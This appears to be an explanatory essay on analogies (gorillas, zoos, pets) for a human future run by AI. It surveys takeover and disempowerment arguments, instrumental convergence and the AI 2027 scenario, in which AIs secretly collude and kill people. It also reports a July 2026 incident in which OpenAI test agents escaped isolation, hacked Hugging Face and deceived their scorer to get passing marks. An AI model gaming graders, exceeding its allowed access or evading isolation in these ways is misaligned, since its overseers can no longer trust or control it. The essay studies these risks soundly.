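# Zoo Animals, Pets and Passengers: Analogies for a Human Future Run by AI

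## What it would mean for humans to lose control of their future

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have long asked what would become of people if machines outperformed them at nearly everything. One possible answer is extinction. Another is that people survive, perhaps in comfort, but decide nothing important because AI systems run the economy, the state and the research that shapes the future. No society has ever lived like that, so researchers and essayists reason about it by analogy, comparing humans after advanced AI to gorillas, zoo animals, pets, passengers and infants. Each comparison carries an argument about how people would fare, and these arguments conflict.

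The Substack writer Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, recounts a conversation with a man who builds AI at one of the large laboratories. He told her that once superintelligence exists, he could see no course for humanity other than permanent rule by an AI, with luck a benevolent one. He did not prefer this, but he thought it much better than what he feared most, that everyone might die. Teslo calls this arrangement "handover" and describes the people living under it as "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation they no longer direct, which is close in meaning to "passive observers". Her evidence is what she heard in her first three weeks in San Francisco, so it shows that some people in the industry hold this view, but not how many. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an employee speaking in a personal capacity reports a similar impression that the most common vision of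 the institutional future is one in which human primacy ends, though people mostly leave it unsaid and tend to whisper when they voice it.

### Terms, and two senses of losing control

*Superintelligence* means an AI system that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit petitioning to halt the development of superintelligence, uses a similar definition, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. Experts disagree about how near it is. Max Tegmark of MIT told CBS that people are getting close to being outsmarted, while Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said that today's systems are nowhere near matching humans' general capabilities.

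*Alignment* is how closely an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its makers or users intend. In a *takeover*, one or more AI systems seize decisive power against human wishes. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of a takeover at roughly even if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes they will do better, but still thinks the risk is exceptionally high.

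*Disempowerment* is the loss of people's ability to shape what happens to them, whether or not anyone harms or kills them. The term is broader than takeover because people can also give power away. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion about advanced AI and describes both kinds of loss. In some scenarios, a single system cooperates until it is strong enough to turn on its operators. In others, people are replaced across economic, political and social functions, and control gradually passes to the AI systems that replace them.

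Writers use *loss of control* both of a single AI system and of society as a whole. People lose control of a system when they can no longer correct, stop or redirect it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running their own evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Christiano thinks the episode followed almost the same arc as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over fully. OpenAI had lost control of those agents for a time, but society had not lost control of AI. In September the company could still pause training and evaluation of its most capable models, as it recalled in an essay summarised in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

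Conversely, a society could lose control even if every system did its job and none disobeyed an order. Amadori and colleagues describe how organisations might delegate more and more decisions to AI because their competitors do, until the systems are so embedded in infrastructure that nobody dares to switch them off. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024), a review of 86 documents, also has separate entries for "control", meaning AI acting against human interests, and "irreversible change", meaning lasting damage to social structures and relationships. The review covers the risks discussed in the literature but does not assess whether they are plausible, so the split is evidence only of how researchers think.

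Better alignment would help with a disobedient system, but it might not keep society in charge. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, make this point in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, where they propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes their reason, which is that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. People who cannot follow what a system is doing have to trust that its intentions are good, and they could not tell if those intentions changed. Altman has also said that control could pass to AI by accident or by design, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

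### Catastrophe without extinction

Humans could lose control of their future well before they go extinct. Amadori and colleagues quote the AI researcher David Dalrymple, who thought human extinction was still 10 to 20 years away but an irrecoverable loss of control was one to five years away. He thought humans could lose control through economic competition or parasitic psychological dependence.

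Many writers nonetheless call both outcomes *existential catastrophes* because of how philosophers have defined the term. Nick Bostrom, who introduced the idea of existential risk in a 2002 paper, included any outcome that either destroys intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limits its potential. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions cover extinction as well as a bad state of affairs that people survive but can never recover from.

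The literature on AI has adopted this grouping of extinction with permanent disempowerment, sometimes without comment. Amadori and colleagues label one school of thought the "extinction doctrine" even though it includes scenarios with survivors, because they consider all its outcomes comparable to extinction in magnitude and irrevocability. *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* instead treats permanent disempowerment as the general outcome and extinction as an example of it. Calling the two comparable is a value judgement, though, and the laboratory researcher in Teslo's essay clearly does not share it.

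The definitions also set two conditions. The loss has to be permanent, so a century of AI rule that people could end whenever they liked would not qualify, and it has to include most of humanity's potential. Supporters of handing control to AIs deny that doing so would destroy most of that potential. In Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover*, the blogger Scott Alexander distinguishes "successionism", the view that AIs should take over and kill humans or trample on their interests, from "handoverism", the view that people should put their own interests first and will find that aligned AIs in positions of control serve those interests well. He rejects successionism and finds handoverism plausible. He argues that the state is a service provider that supplies public order, coordination and redistribution. If robots collected rubbish more safely than people do, we would automate the job,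 and he sees no reason to exempt legislators or presidents.

Teslo objects because she doubts that anyone could establish an AI's benevolence well enough to hand it a society, and because she cannot see when most of humanity would get to consent. The deeper disagreement is about why self-government is valuable. If it is valuable only for its results, people lose nothing under a ruler who gets better results, and Alexander's conclusion follows once the AI is aligned. If deciding for themselves is part of what humans could have become, they lose something under even the best ruler, and a permanent loss might be large enough to meet Bostrom's and Ord's definitions. OpenAI opposes handover and, according to Free Press Journal, would rather forgo superintelligence permanently than have people surrender control of the future to get it. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026)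 agrees that handover is unwanted, but he thinks the AI companies have no better solution and that every alternative he knows of, except not building superintelligence, is at least as doomed.

### Two kinds of watching

"Passive observer" can describe two quite different people. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) describes a friend who asked Claude, Anthropic's AI system, to optimise a tool-assisted speedrun of the video game *Pokémon Blue*, a playthrough in which software helps to find the fastest possible inputs. The friend had never run the game, but after a couple of days of prompting he had a world record. Zhou mentions this alongside Alexander's idea that people might simply ask a godlike and benevolent AI to arrange the universe as it sees fit, and he reports the same feeling about both.

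Zhou's friend may have felt the same as a person watching an AI arrange the universe, but their positions differ. The friend watched a machine do something he could have done himself, more slowly. He can still take up the game, and nothing in his life depends on the record. The person watching the AI is part of what it arranges. She cannot opt out, and whether she can ever take the task back depends on the AI.

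Some people would fall between these positions. *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction*, a column in The Indian Express, describes an official who nominally supervises an AI system but cannot understand its reasoning, test its conclusions or step in fast enough. The official keeps the title and the legal responsibility but has little control. This matters because a society could move from harmless watching to the harmful kind without ever choosing to, if people give up activities such as governing, investing and commanding armies. The term "gradual disempowerment" refers to this worry.

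### How an argument from analogy works

Suppose a woman is about to rent a third-floor flat. She has not spent a winter there, but she knows that the walls of a similar flat on the second floor go mouldy every January, so she concludes that hers will too. The second-floor flat is her *source*, the familiar case she reasons from, and the third-floor flat is her *target*, the unfamiliar case she reasons to.

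| | Second-floor flat (source) | Third-floor flat (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Uninsulated north wall | Uninsulated north wall |
| Similarity | Green front door | Green front door |
| Difference | No bathroom fan | Bathroom fan |
| Inferred feature | Mould every winter | Probably mould every winter |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form of an argument from analogy: a source S resembles a target T in certain known respects, S has some further feature Q, and therefore T also has Q or something like it. The conclusion never follows with certainty. The table's layout comes from the philosopher of science Mary Hesse, who distinguished horizontal relations, which run across a row and match a feature of the source with one of the target, from vertical relations, which run down a column and connect features within a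 single case.

Most of the strength of the woman's argument comes from a vertical relation. Moist indoor air condenses on a cold wall, and mould grows where the wall stays wet. The matching green door adds no support, and neither would ten more similarities of that kind. The fan is a *disanalogy*, a difference that weakens the inference, because it removes the moist air on which the mould depends. A different doorbell would not weaken it. Bartha (2009), in *By Parallel Reasoning*, makes this point general by requiring a good analogical argument to state a clear relationship that is capable of generalisation. The link between cold walls and moisture generalises from one flat to another, but there is no reason to expect that a link between green doors and mould would.

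In *Analogy*, the psychologist Gentner (2025) defines analogy as the same system of relations holding across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements resemble one another. A comparison between AI systems and zookeepers is therefore open to objection if zookeepers have a reason for feeding animals that an AI would lack, but not because an AI has no hands or uniform.

Analogical arguments vary widely in strength. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that the other planets, like Earth, orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that they too had inhabitants. The similarities were real, but he had no account of how any of them produces life, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites his argument as an example of very weak analogical support. The pharmacologist Schaumann drew a more successful analogy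 in 1934. He noticed that a synthetic compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine, and conjectured that it shared morphine's narcotic effects. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually humans showed that it was an effective painkiller.

Schaumann could test the target of his analogy, but nobody can yet do that with a society under superintelligence. The comparisons with zoos and pets are therefore closer to Reid's situation, except where someone can name a mechanism that would carry over. Easwaran, in a review of *By Parallel Reasoning*, notes that people typically use analogies in areas they do not yet understand well enough for stronger arguments, and advanced AI is such an area. Bartha (2020) agrees with the philosopher John Norton that analogical reasoning has no universal formal schema, so there is no formula for scoring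 the comparisons, and each argument has to rest on facts about its own subject. Some critics would drop the imagery altogether. Programmable Mutter's *Machine god metaphors eat your brain* argues that talk of machine gods discards the most important information.

### Four questions for every comparison

Every analogy for life under AI has a stronger party and a weaker one, with humans as the weaker. Asking the same four questions about each source helps to identify the power relations between the two parties and to compare sources that suggest different conclusions.

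1. How did the stronger party come to be stronger?
2. Why does it keep the weaker one?
3. What does the weaker one get?
4. Can the weaker one undo the arrangement?

How the stronger party got its strength matters because it determines whether the weaker party had any say in what the stronger one would be like. People would build the first superintelligence, or at least the systems that built it, so an analogy in which the weaker party had no hand in making the stronger one leaves out part of the relationship between people and AI.

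Each analogy depends on why the stronger party keeps the weaker one. If it feeds and shelters the weaker party because it profits from doing so, the analogy supports human survival only if an AI would profit too. Supporters of handing control to AI instead expect it to look after humans because it is aligned, so their argument is as strong as the case that alignment will succeed and last.

What the weaker party gets is separate from why the stronger party provides it. Two equally secure arrangements can differ greatly in how good they are to live in, since one may offer only food and safety while another also offers space, company and some choice about how to spend the day.

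Under Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, a loss of control is existential only if it is permanent, so it matters whether the weaker party can undo the arrangement. People who can take back the power they have handed over have delegated it, much as they do to a pilot or a parliament. Teslo's researcher expected AI rule to be permanent. OpenAI proposes capability thresholds to try to preserve people's ability to take back control. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards in place before passing each threshold, and the company wants the criteria for the first to focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

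## Gorillas: the argument from greater intelligence

A gorilla is far stronger than a person, yet people decide whether gorillas keep their forests, and the gorillas have no say. Many writers on AI start from this fact and reason roughly as follows:

1. Humans control what happens to gorillas.
2. They have this control because they are more intelligent.
3. AI systems may become more intelligent than humans.
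4. What happens to humans may therefore come to depend on AI systems.

The conclusion is that humans would depend on AI, whether it treated them well or badly. Humans shoot some gorillas, guard others and keep a few in zoos, and the fate of all of them depends on people. Someone who expects AI to be kind can therefore accept the whole argument. The argument depends almost entirely on the claim that intelligence gave humans control over gorillas, because AI would have to gain control over humans in the same way.

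In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) uses the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether people can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" once they share the world with machines far more intelligent than they are. He writes that gorillas have "essentially no future beyond that which we [humans] deign to allow" (quoted in the Cato Institute's review of the book).

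### From Turing's rats to Carlsmith's six premises

The comparison with animals is older than the computer. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), the opponents of machinery warn that people will one day rank at least as far below their machines as animals rank below people. Turing (1951) cited the novel in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, and said that we should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

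In another BBC talk that year, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing compared the danger from machines to the theoretical possibility that the pig or the rat might supersede us. Hardly anyone would dispute that possibility, he said, but nobody worries about it because people have lived with pigs and rats for so long without the animals growing much more intelligent. He thought the danger from machines was much closer, some time in the next thousand years. Humans in Turing's comparison might be superseded, whereas the gorillas already have been. He worried about humiliation as well as control. Even if people could keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, he thought our species would feel "greatly humbled".

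In the preface to *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom wrote that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that the fate of humans would depend in the same way on a machine superintelligence. He added that humans have one advantage, since they get to build the superintelligence.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, is more cautious about the comparison. He uses chimpanzees instead of gorillas and calls the argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". He keeps it as a backdrop and rests his case on six premises about the period up to 2070:

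1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as research, strategy and persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power would do for them.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that look attractive to deploy anyway.
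4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gives each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, then multiplies the probabilities. Six premises at 60% each, for example, would give just under 5%. His own estimate was about 5% in April 2021, and he had raised it to more than 10% by May 2022. He calls the estimate highly unstable. None of the premises mentions another species, so a reader who rejects the animal comparison still has to answer this argument.

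### Brains, culture and numbers

One of Carlsmith's doubts about the comparison is that greater intelligence alone does not seem to give one species control over another. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they have never controlled the fate of mice. He adds that human control over other species is also limited, as the difficulty of ridding a city of rats shows.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich offers a different explanation of human dominance in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He argues that humans succeed because they learn from one another and accumulate techniques over generations, many of which no individual could have worked out alone. One of his examples is Burke and Wills, explorers who ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. They ate nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people also ate. Though intelligent, they did not know how to prepare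 it safely, and both men died. Carlsmith cites Henrich for the related point that a single human without help or education would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

The timing also fits Henrich's account. Human brains have changed little in the past 50,000 years, and for nearly all of that time nobody could have decided the fate of gorillas as a species. But over the same period, the number of people and the knowledge they inherited grew.

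If Henrich is right, a single brilliant machine might be no more formidable than a single brilliant castaway. But developers train AI systems on an enormous amount of human writing, so the systems start with much of the inherited knowledge that Burke and Wills lacked. AI systems also do not have to work alone. They are far easier to copy than people, and, as Carlsmith notes, non-human agents can form groups and invent technology too.

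The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face provides some early evidence of this. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them. Over about four days the agents developed customs. One agent created a personal mailbox, which nobody used. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, because the shared message board had become cluttered, and other agents copied it. The agents also adopted rules for vetoing one another's plans and, after a case of mistaken identity, a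 way of signing messages.

The investigators believe the group reached milestones that even very long-lived agents of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. This is the kind of advantage Henrich describes, although four days of it in one setting falls far short of a civilisation. At times the agents' cooperation also broke down into conflict. The investigators had to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis because there was so much material, and they warn that this may have made the activity seem more impressive and coordinated than it was.

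Individual ability still matters alongside culture and numbers, and AI may have room to pull ahead there too. Carlsmith notes that a human brain has about 100 billion neurons, which fire at most a few hundred times a second, and that it runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull. Following Bostrom, he adds that a modern computer's clock runs about ten million times faster than a neuron fires, and that a supercomputer can be the size of a warehouse. These figures show that the brain is nowhere near a physical limit, but not that anyone will build something better, since a pocket calculator's clock also runs faster than a neuron fires.

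Some writers expect AI to pass humans very quickly. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Russell thinks this is plausible but points out that each improvement might be harder than the last, in which case progress would gradually stop. The gorilla argument does not depend on an explosion, because humans gained their power over gorillas very slowly and the slow pace did not help the gorillas.

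Henrich's objection therefore changes the argument without refuting it. Humans control gorillas because a great many intelligent humans share what they learn, and AI systems could come to do the same. This makes the danger more likely to come from a large population of capable machines than from one extraordinary machine. People also have advantages that gorillas lacked, since human institutions can learn and can use AI themselves.

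### Why an AI might want power

Gorillas depend on humans partly because humans want things that affect gorillas. An AI that could outwit everyone but wanted nothing would be no threat. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in a 2019 article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, accuse people who fear AI takeover of confusing intelligence with ambition. They argue that intelligence is the ability to work out how to reach a goal and does not supply the goal. Humans compete for dominance because natural selection favoured ancestors who did, but machines have no such ancestors and their makers have no reason to give them that drive.

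Russell can accept almost all of this. He does not expect anyone to build a machine whose purpose is to take over the world, and he thinks profit or user engagement is a more likely goal. But he replies that a machine can seek power without having a drive for it. Suppose its only objective is to fetch coffee. It cannot do that if someone switches it off first, so a sufficiently intelligent machine has a reason to disable its off-switch. Russell says the same of a machine that is curing cancer or calculating the digits of pi. Self-preservation is an *instrumental goal*, one that helps an agent reach some other goal. Money, computing power and knowledge are useful in the same way. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental ones.

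Carlsmith uses this idea to distinguish AI from other dangerous technologies. A nuclear accident can spread contamination that is very hard to clean up, but the contamination is not trying to spread. An AI system that wanted to finish its task after its operators stopped trusting it might try to stop them from correcting it, and it might be better at resisting correction than they are at imposing it.

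The human treatment of gorillas supports Russell's reply. People who clear a forest usually want timber or farmland. Few of them want to dominate gorillas, but the gorillas still lose their home. Pinker and LeCun are probably right that intelligence brings no lust for power, but this is less reassuring than they suggest, because humans harm gorillas even without that motive.

Instrumental convergence implies that power would be useful for many goals, but seeking it may not always be worth the trouble. A machine with five minutes to fetch a coffee would gain little from seizing a power station. Carlsmith claims only that agents that plan in suitable ways and understand their situation would, by default, have incentives to seek power. An agent might also care more about other things, such as obeying the law or doing what it was told, than about finishing the job.

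Russell's own solution depends on one such exception, since he says that self-preservation follows from having a *definite* objective. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* proposes machines that must pursue human objectives but are uncertain what those objectives are. If someone reaches for the off-switch, such a machine has evidence that it is about to do something people do not want, and so has a reason to let them switch it off. Russell thinks this uncertainty would make AI more controllable and more deferential. If he is right, the coffee machine's resistance comes from how its makers set its goal, not from its intelligence, which brings the argument back to how much control the makers have.

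### Gorillas did not build humans

Carlsmith thinks the most important weakness in the animal comparison is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. The same is true of gorillas. Russell jokes that the gorillas' ancestors created the human line by accident, but they could not have rejected the result. AI companies, by contrast, choose what to train their systems on, which behaviour to reward, how to test the results and whether to release them. In terms of the four questions, the weaker party has a large influence on how the stronger one is created and what it is like. Breeding animals for human purposes might be a better comparison, except that humans would be trying to breed something more capable than themselves.

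This is a serious difference, and it would defeat the argument if building something meant being able to decide what it wants. Russell thinks it does not, because people are bad at stating what they want. He calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then found that this included his food and his family. Russell imagines asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It reads the biomedical literature within hours and then gives every living person tumours, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. Someone could add a rule against this, but they would then have to foresee the next disaster too. Engineers can find the missing rules for a self-driving car in simulators and over millions of miles of test driving, but Russell worries that there is no simulator for a system that can affect the whole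 world.

The cancer example is still relevant because an AI system can understand what people want without being motivated by it. People can now explain a request to a system in ordinary language, and it will usually understand that they do not want tumours. But developers do not write a modern system's goals into it line by line. They reward some behaviour and discourage other behaviour, and the resulting system may have learned something slightly different from what they intended. Turing described a version of this problem in 1951 in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, where he said that people can give a machine its orders without knowing what the consequences will be, much as someone can plant a seed without understanding germination.

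Carlsmith also finds the comparison between evolution and machine learning "somewhat sobering". Evolution favoured humans who left more descendants, yet humans invented contraception. A process can select strongly for one thing and still produce minds that care about something else. Developers might do better because, unlike evolution, they have foresight, but Carlsmith treats whether their control will be good enough as a separate question.

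Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, goes further and argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI. He observes that researchers have been working on the problem without proof that it can be solved. He deliberately analyses the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and thinks anything short of complete safety is inadequate when humanity is at stake. Someone who accepts a low remaining risk could agree that complete control is impossible and still think that building AI puts humans in a far better position than the gorillas.

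Hendrycks (2023) gives a different reply in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He grants that each developer can shape its own systems, but argues that this would not let anyone shape the population of AI systems as a whole. Natural selection operates wherever things vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they spread, and he expects AI systems to do all three. Companies will adapt many agents to different tasks, copy the ones that work and drop the rest. Hendrycks expects the winners to be "selfish", by which he means that they pursue their own interests with little regard for humans.

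Hendrycks illustrates this with two companies. One tells its agent never to break the law, while the other tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it can always do at least as well and will sometimes do better. Competitors then face pressure to relax their own rules. Managers also check the agents' work less and less as months pass without a mistake. Even if some developers build AI that cares about people, he thinks less scrupulous developers will build agents that outcompete it. AI generations could also be very short, so this might happen much faster than biological evolution.

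Hendrycks's argument is weakest in its account of which AI systems succeed. At first, an AI system spreads because people buy it, and people have some reason to avoid a product that deceives them. Courts and regulators can also make the second company's instruction expensive. Selection by customers can favour helpful traits as well as dangerous ones, as it did with guide dogs and fighting dogs. The argument is therefore strongest where buyers cannot see how an agent gets its results, or where the harm falls on someone else. Hendrycks calls his story speculative and far from certain, and he proposes ways to change what selection favours, including limits on what agents may do and institutions that encourage cooperation. On his argument, human control of AI is a problem of coordination among its builders, whereas gorillas never had the chance to try coordinating.

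### A test case from July 2026

The Hugging Face incident tests the idea that people can rely on AI because they build it. OpenAI trained the agents, chose their tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability, and instructed each agent to attack its target only through one specified weakness. This was impossible for perhaps 30% to 40% of the benchmark's targets. Many of the agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, found one another and began to cooperate. About 700 of them eventually joined the attack on Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their instructions.

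Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to carry out the attack mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into giving them a pass. Stealing the answers seemed to matter less to them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a shorter summary of the findings, reports that the agents put great effort into deceiving the scorer but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

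This is evidence that building a system and giving it clear instructions is not enough to control it. The agents realised that their actions were out of scope and unethical, and they went ahead anyway. Their motive also fits the reply to Pinker and LeCun fairly well. The investigators describe no ambition to rule anything. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and access to another company's computers looked like a useful step towards it.

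Some of the agents' behavior fits Russell's account less well. His coffee machine protects itself because it cannot succeed once it is off, but several of OpenAI's agents volunteered to gather information for the others through experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances. Many of these agents had little left to lose, because they were almost out of budget or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. But the investigators also found a general inclination to help peers, and one OpenAI researcher said the company had trained agents to collaborate in some cases. The attack may therefore have come partly from a trait that the developers had encouraged for good reasons but that appeared where nobody wanted it, which would make it more like King Midas's wish than a struggle for survival.

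Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Developers who can produce one such agent may be able to produce more, although nobody has yet publicly explained why this agent differed from the hundreds that joined in.

The incident is weak evidence about AI systems in general. About 95% of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the company had switched off some safeguards on the other model for the test. The investigators did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced it. The role of training matters most for the objection that humans design AI, because OpenAI can fix a few badly chosen rewards, but a cause common to all training of this kind would be much harder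 to remove. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to check whether developers can trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and whether their planned fixes would work.

One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one we get. Gorillas had no warning shots they could have understood, so people are better placed in this respect too, provided they act on the ones they get.

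People also regained control in July. Many of the agents stopped running at about the same moment on 12 July, probably because some outside process killed them, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. A few of the remaining agents noticed that they had lost access and waited for it to return. OpenAI has since said that the compromise of its own systems continued beyond 13 July. Turing's suggestion of turning off the power at strategic moments still more or less works on agents like these. Russell argues that it would stop working on a system intelligent enough to anticipate it.

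## Zoo animals: survival in captivity

Most gorillas live in forests, but people keep some in zoos, where they get food, medical care and protection from poachers. Several writers on AI imagine humans ending up the same way. Their predictions differ widely on how many people would survive and what purpose the captives would serve.

### Tegmark's zookeeper

The physicist Max Tegmark, who told CBS that people are close to being outsmarted, set out twelve possible futures in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). He called one of them "Zookeeper". Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarises it as a world where an all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. The other eleven are:

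| Future | What happens |
|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploaded minds and superintelligences live in peace thanks to property rights |
| Egalitarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploaded minds live in peace without property, on a guaranteed income |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI openly runs society under strict rules, and most people approve |
| Protector god | A hidden AI makes people happier while letting them feel in control |
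| Enslaved god | People confine a superintelligence and use its inventions for good or ill |
| Gatekeeper | A superintelligence interferes only to stop anyone from building another |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state bans some kinds of AI research |
| Reversion | People return to pre-technological life |
| Conquerors | An AI gets rid of humans by a method they do not understand |
| Descendants | AIs replace humans, who come to see them as worthy children |
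| Self-destruction | Humans wipe themselves out by other means first |

SuperSummary sorts Tegmark's twelve scenarios into peaceful coexistence, human extinction and the prevention of superintelligence. Innovation Vista's summary places Zookeeper under coexistence, as a future in which a friendly AI wants to live alongside humans. This makes the zookeeper sound kinder than it does in the book. Tegmark remarks there that people design zoos to please human visitors more than pandas, so he expects life in the AI's zoo to be less fulfilling than it could be. A commentator quoted in The Blaze's *MIT's AI future scenarios range from Star Trek utopia to human extinction* describes an even more pleasant zoo, "a protected, comfortable state similar to a nature reserve", and omits that the humans in it lament their fate.

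Tegmark also asked the public which future they would prefer. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) charts the answers of the first 14,866 respondents but doesn't give percentages in the text. The survey accompanied the book and was open to anyone online, so even exact figures would mostly show what people already interested in the subject wanted.

### Kokotajlo and the loss of habitat

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI until 2024 and now runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the development of AI. On Channel 4 News in September 2026, he predicted that most people would die because AI systems had taken over their habitat. He added that the systems would perhaps keep a few people in zoos for scientific purposes. The IBTimes UK headline, *OpenAI Researcher Claims Humanity Will Be Placed in 'Zoos' for 'Scientific Purposes'* (2026), omits the "perhaps" and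 refers to all of humanity instead of a few survivors. Someone who read only the headline could think he expected most people to be held captive rather than to die.

His argument can be set out like this:

1. AI systems and robots come to run the economy without needing human workers.
2. Whatever the systems are trying to achieve, more factories, power stations and computers would help, so they keep building.
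3. The building uses up land, water and other things that people need to live.
4. The systems do not care enough about people to leave them room.
5. People cannot stop them.
6. Most people therefore die, though killing them was never the aim.
7. The systems may still find some use for a few humans, and keep those alive.

The zoo appears only in the last step, so showing that no AI would ever want a zoo would not affect the first six. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same argument without captives. He says on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems do not care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to "die as a side effect".

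The second step applies instrumental convergence. The third depends heavily on growth. Suppose that robot industry covers a thousandth of the world's land and doubles its area every year. After five years it would cover about 3%, which people could probably tolerate. Five years later it would cover everything. People would have most of the land for most of that time, and might not feel much pressure to act until the last few doublings. But industry could stop growing well short of that, because materials run out or because the systems can satisfy their goals with less.

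Alignment is supposed to prevent the fourth step. That step requires only that an AI be indifferent to people, but an AI that cared about them even slightly might leave them some room.

The writer Mike Brock would object most strongly to the fifth step. In *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, Brock (2026) complains that podcast guests compare people to animals without saying which properties of the animal's situation also apply to people. He thinks the gorilla only gives listeners a picture of helplessness, and that an argument would have to identify what the machine can do and how that becomes power over people who may oppose it. Kokotajlo's argument partly addresses this objection because it relies on a process, industrial expansion, that does not depend on people resembling gorillas. But unlike gorillas, who cannot object to a logging concession, people own the land and have courts and armies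 to defend it, and Kokotajlo still has to explain why none of these would work.

### How people lose in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues offered one explanation in *AI 2027*, a scenario they published in April 2025. In its "race" ending, the United States and China keep competing and oversight fails, while in its other ending, people slow down in time. Kokotajlo treats the race ending as the default, according to gcoleman86's Substack essay *The OpenAI Whistleblower Who Puts The Odds Of Human Extinction At Seventy*.

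In the race ending, people do not defend their land because they do not realise they need to. American and Chinese AI systems secretly agree on a joint successor, Consensus-1, and present it to the public as a way of keeping the peace. Robots fill special economic zones and then large parts of the ocean. By 2030 the only space left is where people live, and the AI easily gets permission to expand there too because it has captured governments and the media. It builds around people for about three months. When they get in the way, it kills nearly all of them with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

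This differs somewhat from what Kokotajlo described on Channel 4. Here the AI also wants the habitat, but it deliberately kills people before the factories have crowded them out. The difference affects whether anyone might survive in a zoo. If people died slowly of pollution and hunger, some might hold out for years in places the machines had not reached, and an AI could collect them with little effort. An AI that released a plague to clear the land would have to decide in advance to spare someone.

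The AI in *AI 2027* kills every human, though it stores human genomes and scans of its victims' brains. It keeps a population of engineered, human-like creatures on Earth, which *AI 2027* says are to humans what corgis are to wolves. The creatures sit all day in something like an office, looking at reports of what the machines are doing and excitedly approving of everything. They satisfy one of the AI's drives, presumably left over from training that rewarded it for human approval. Unlike a zoo, which keeps real animals, the AI has kept only the human trait it wanted, approval, and removed any trait that might lead the creatures to withhold it.

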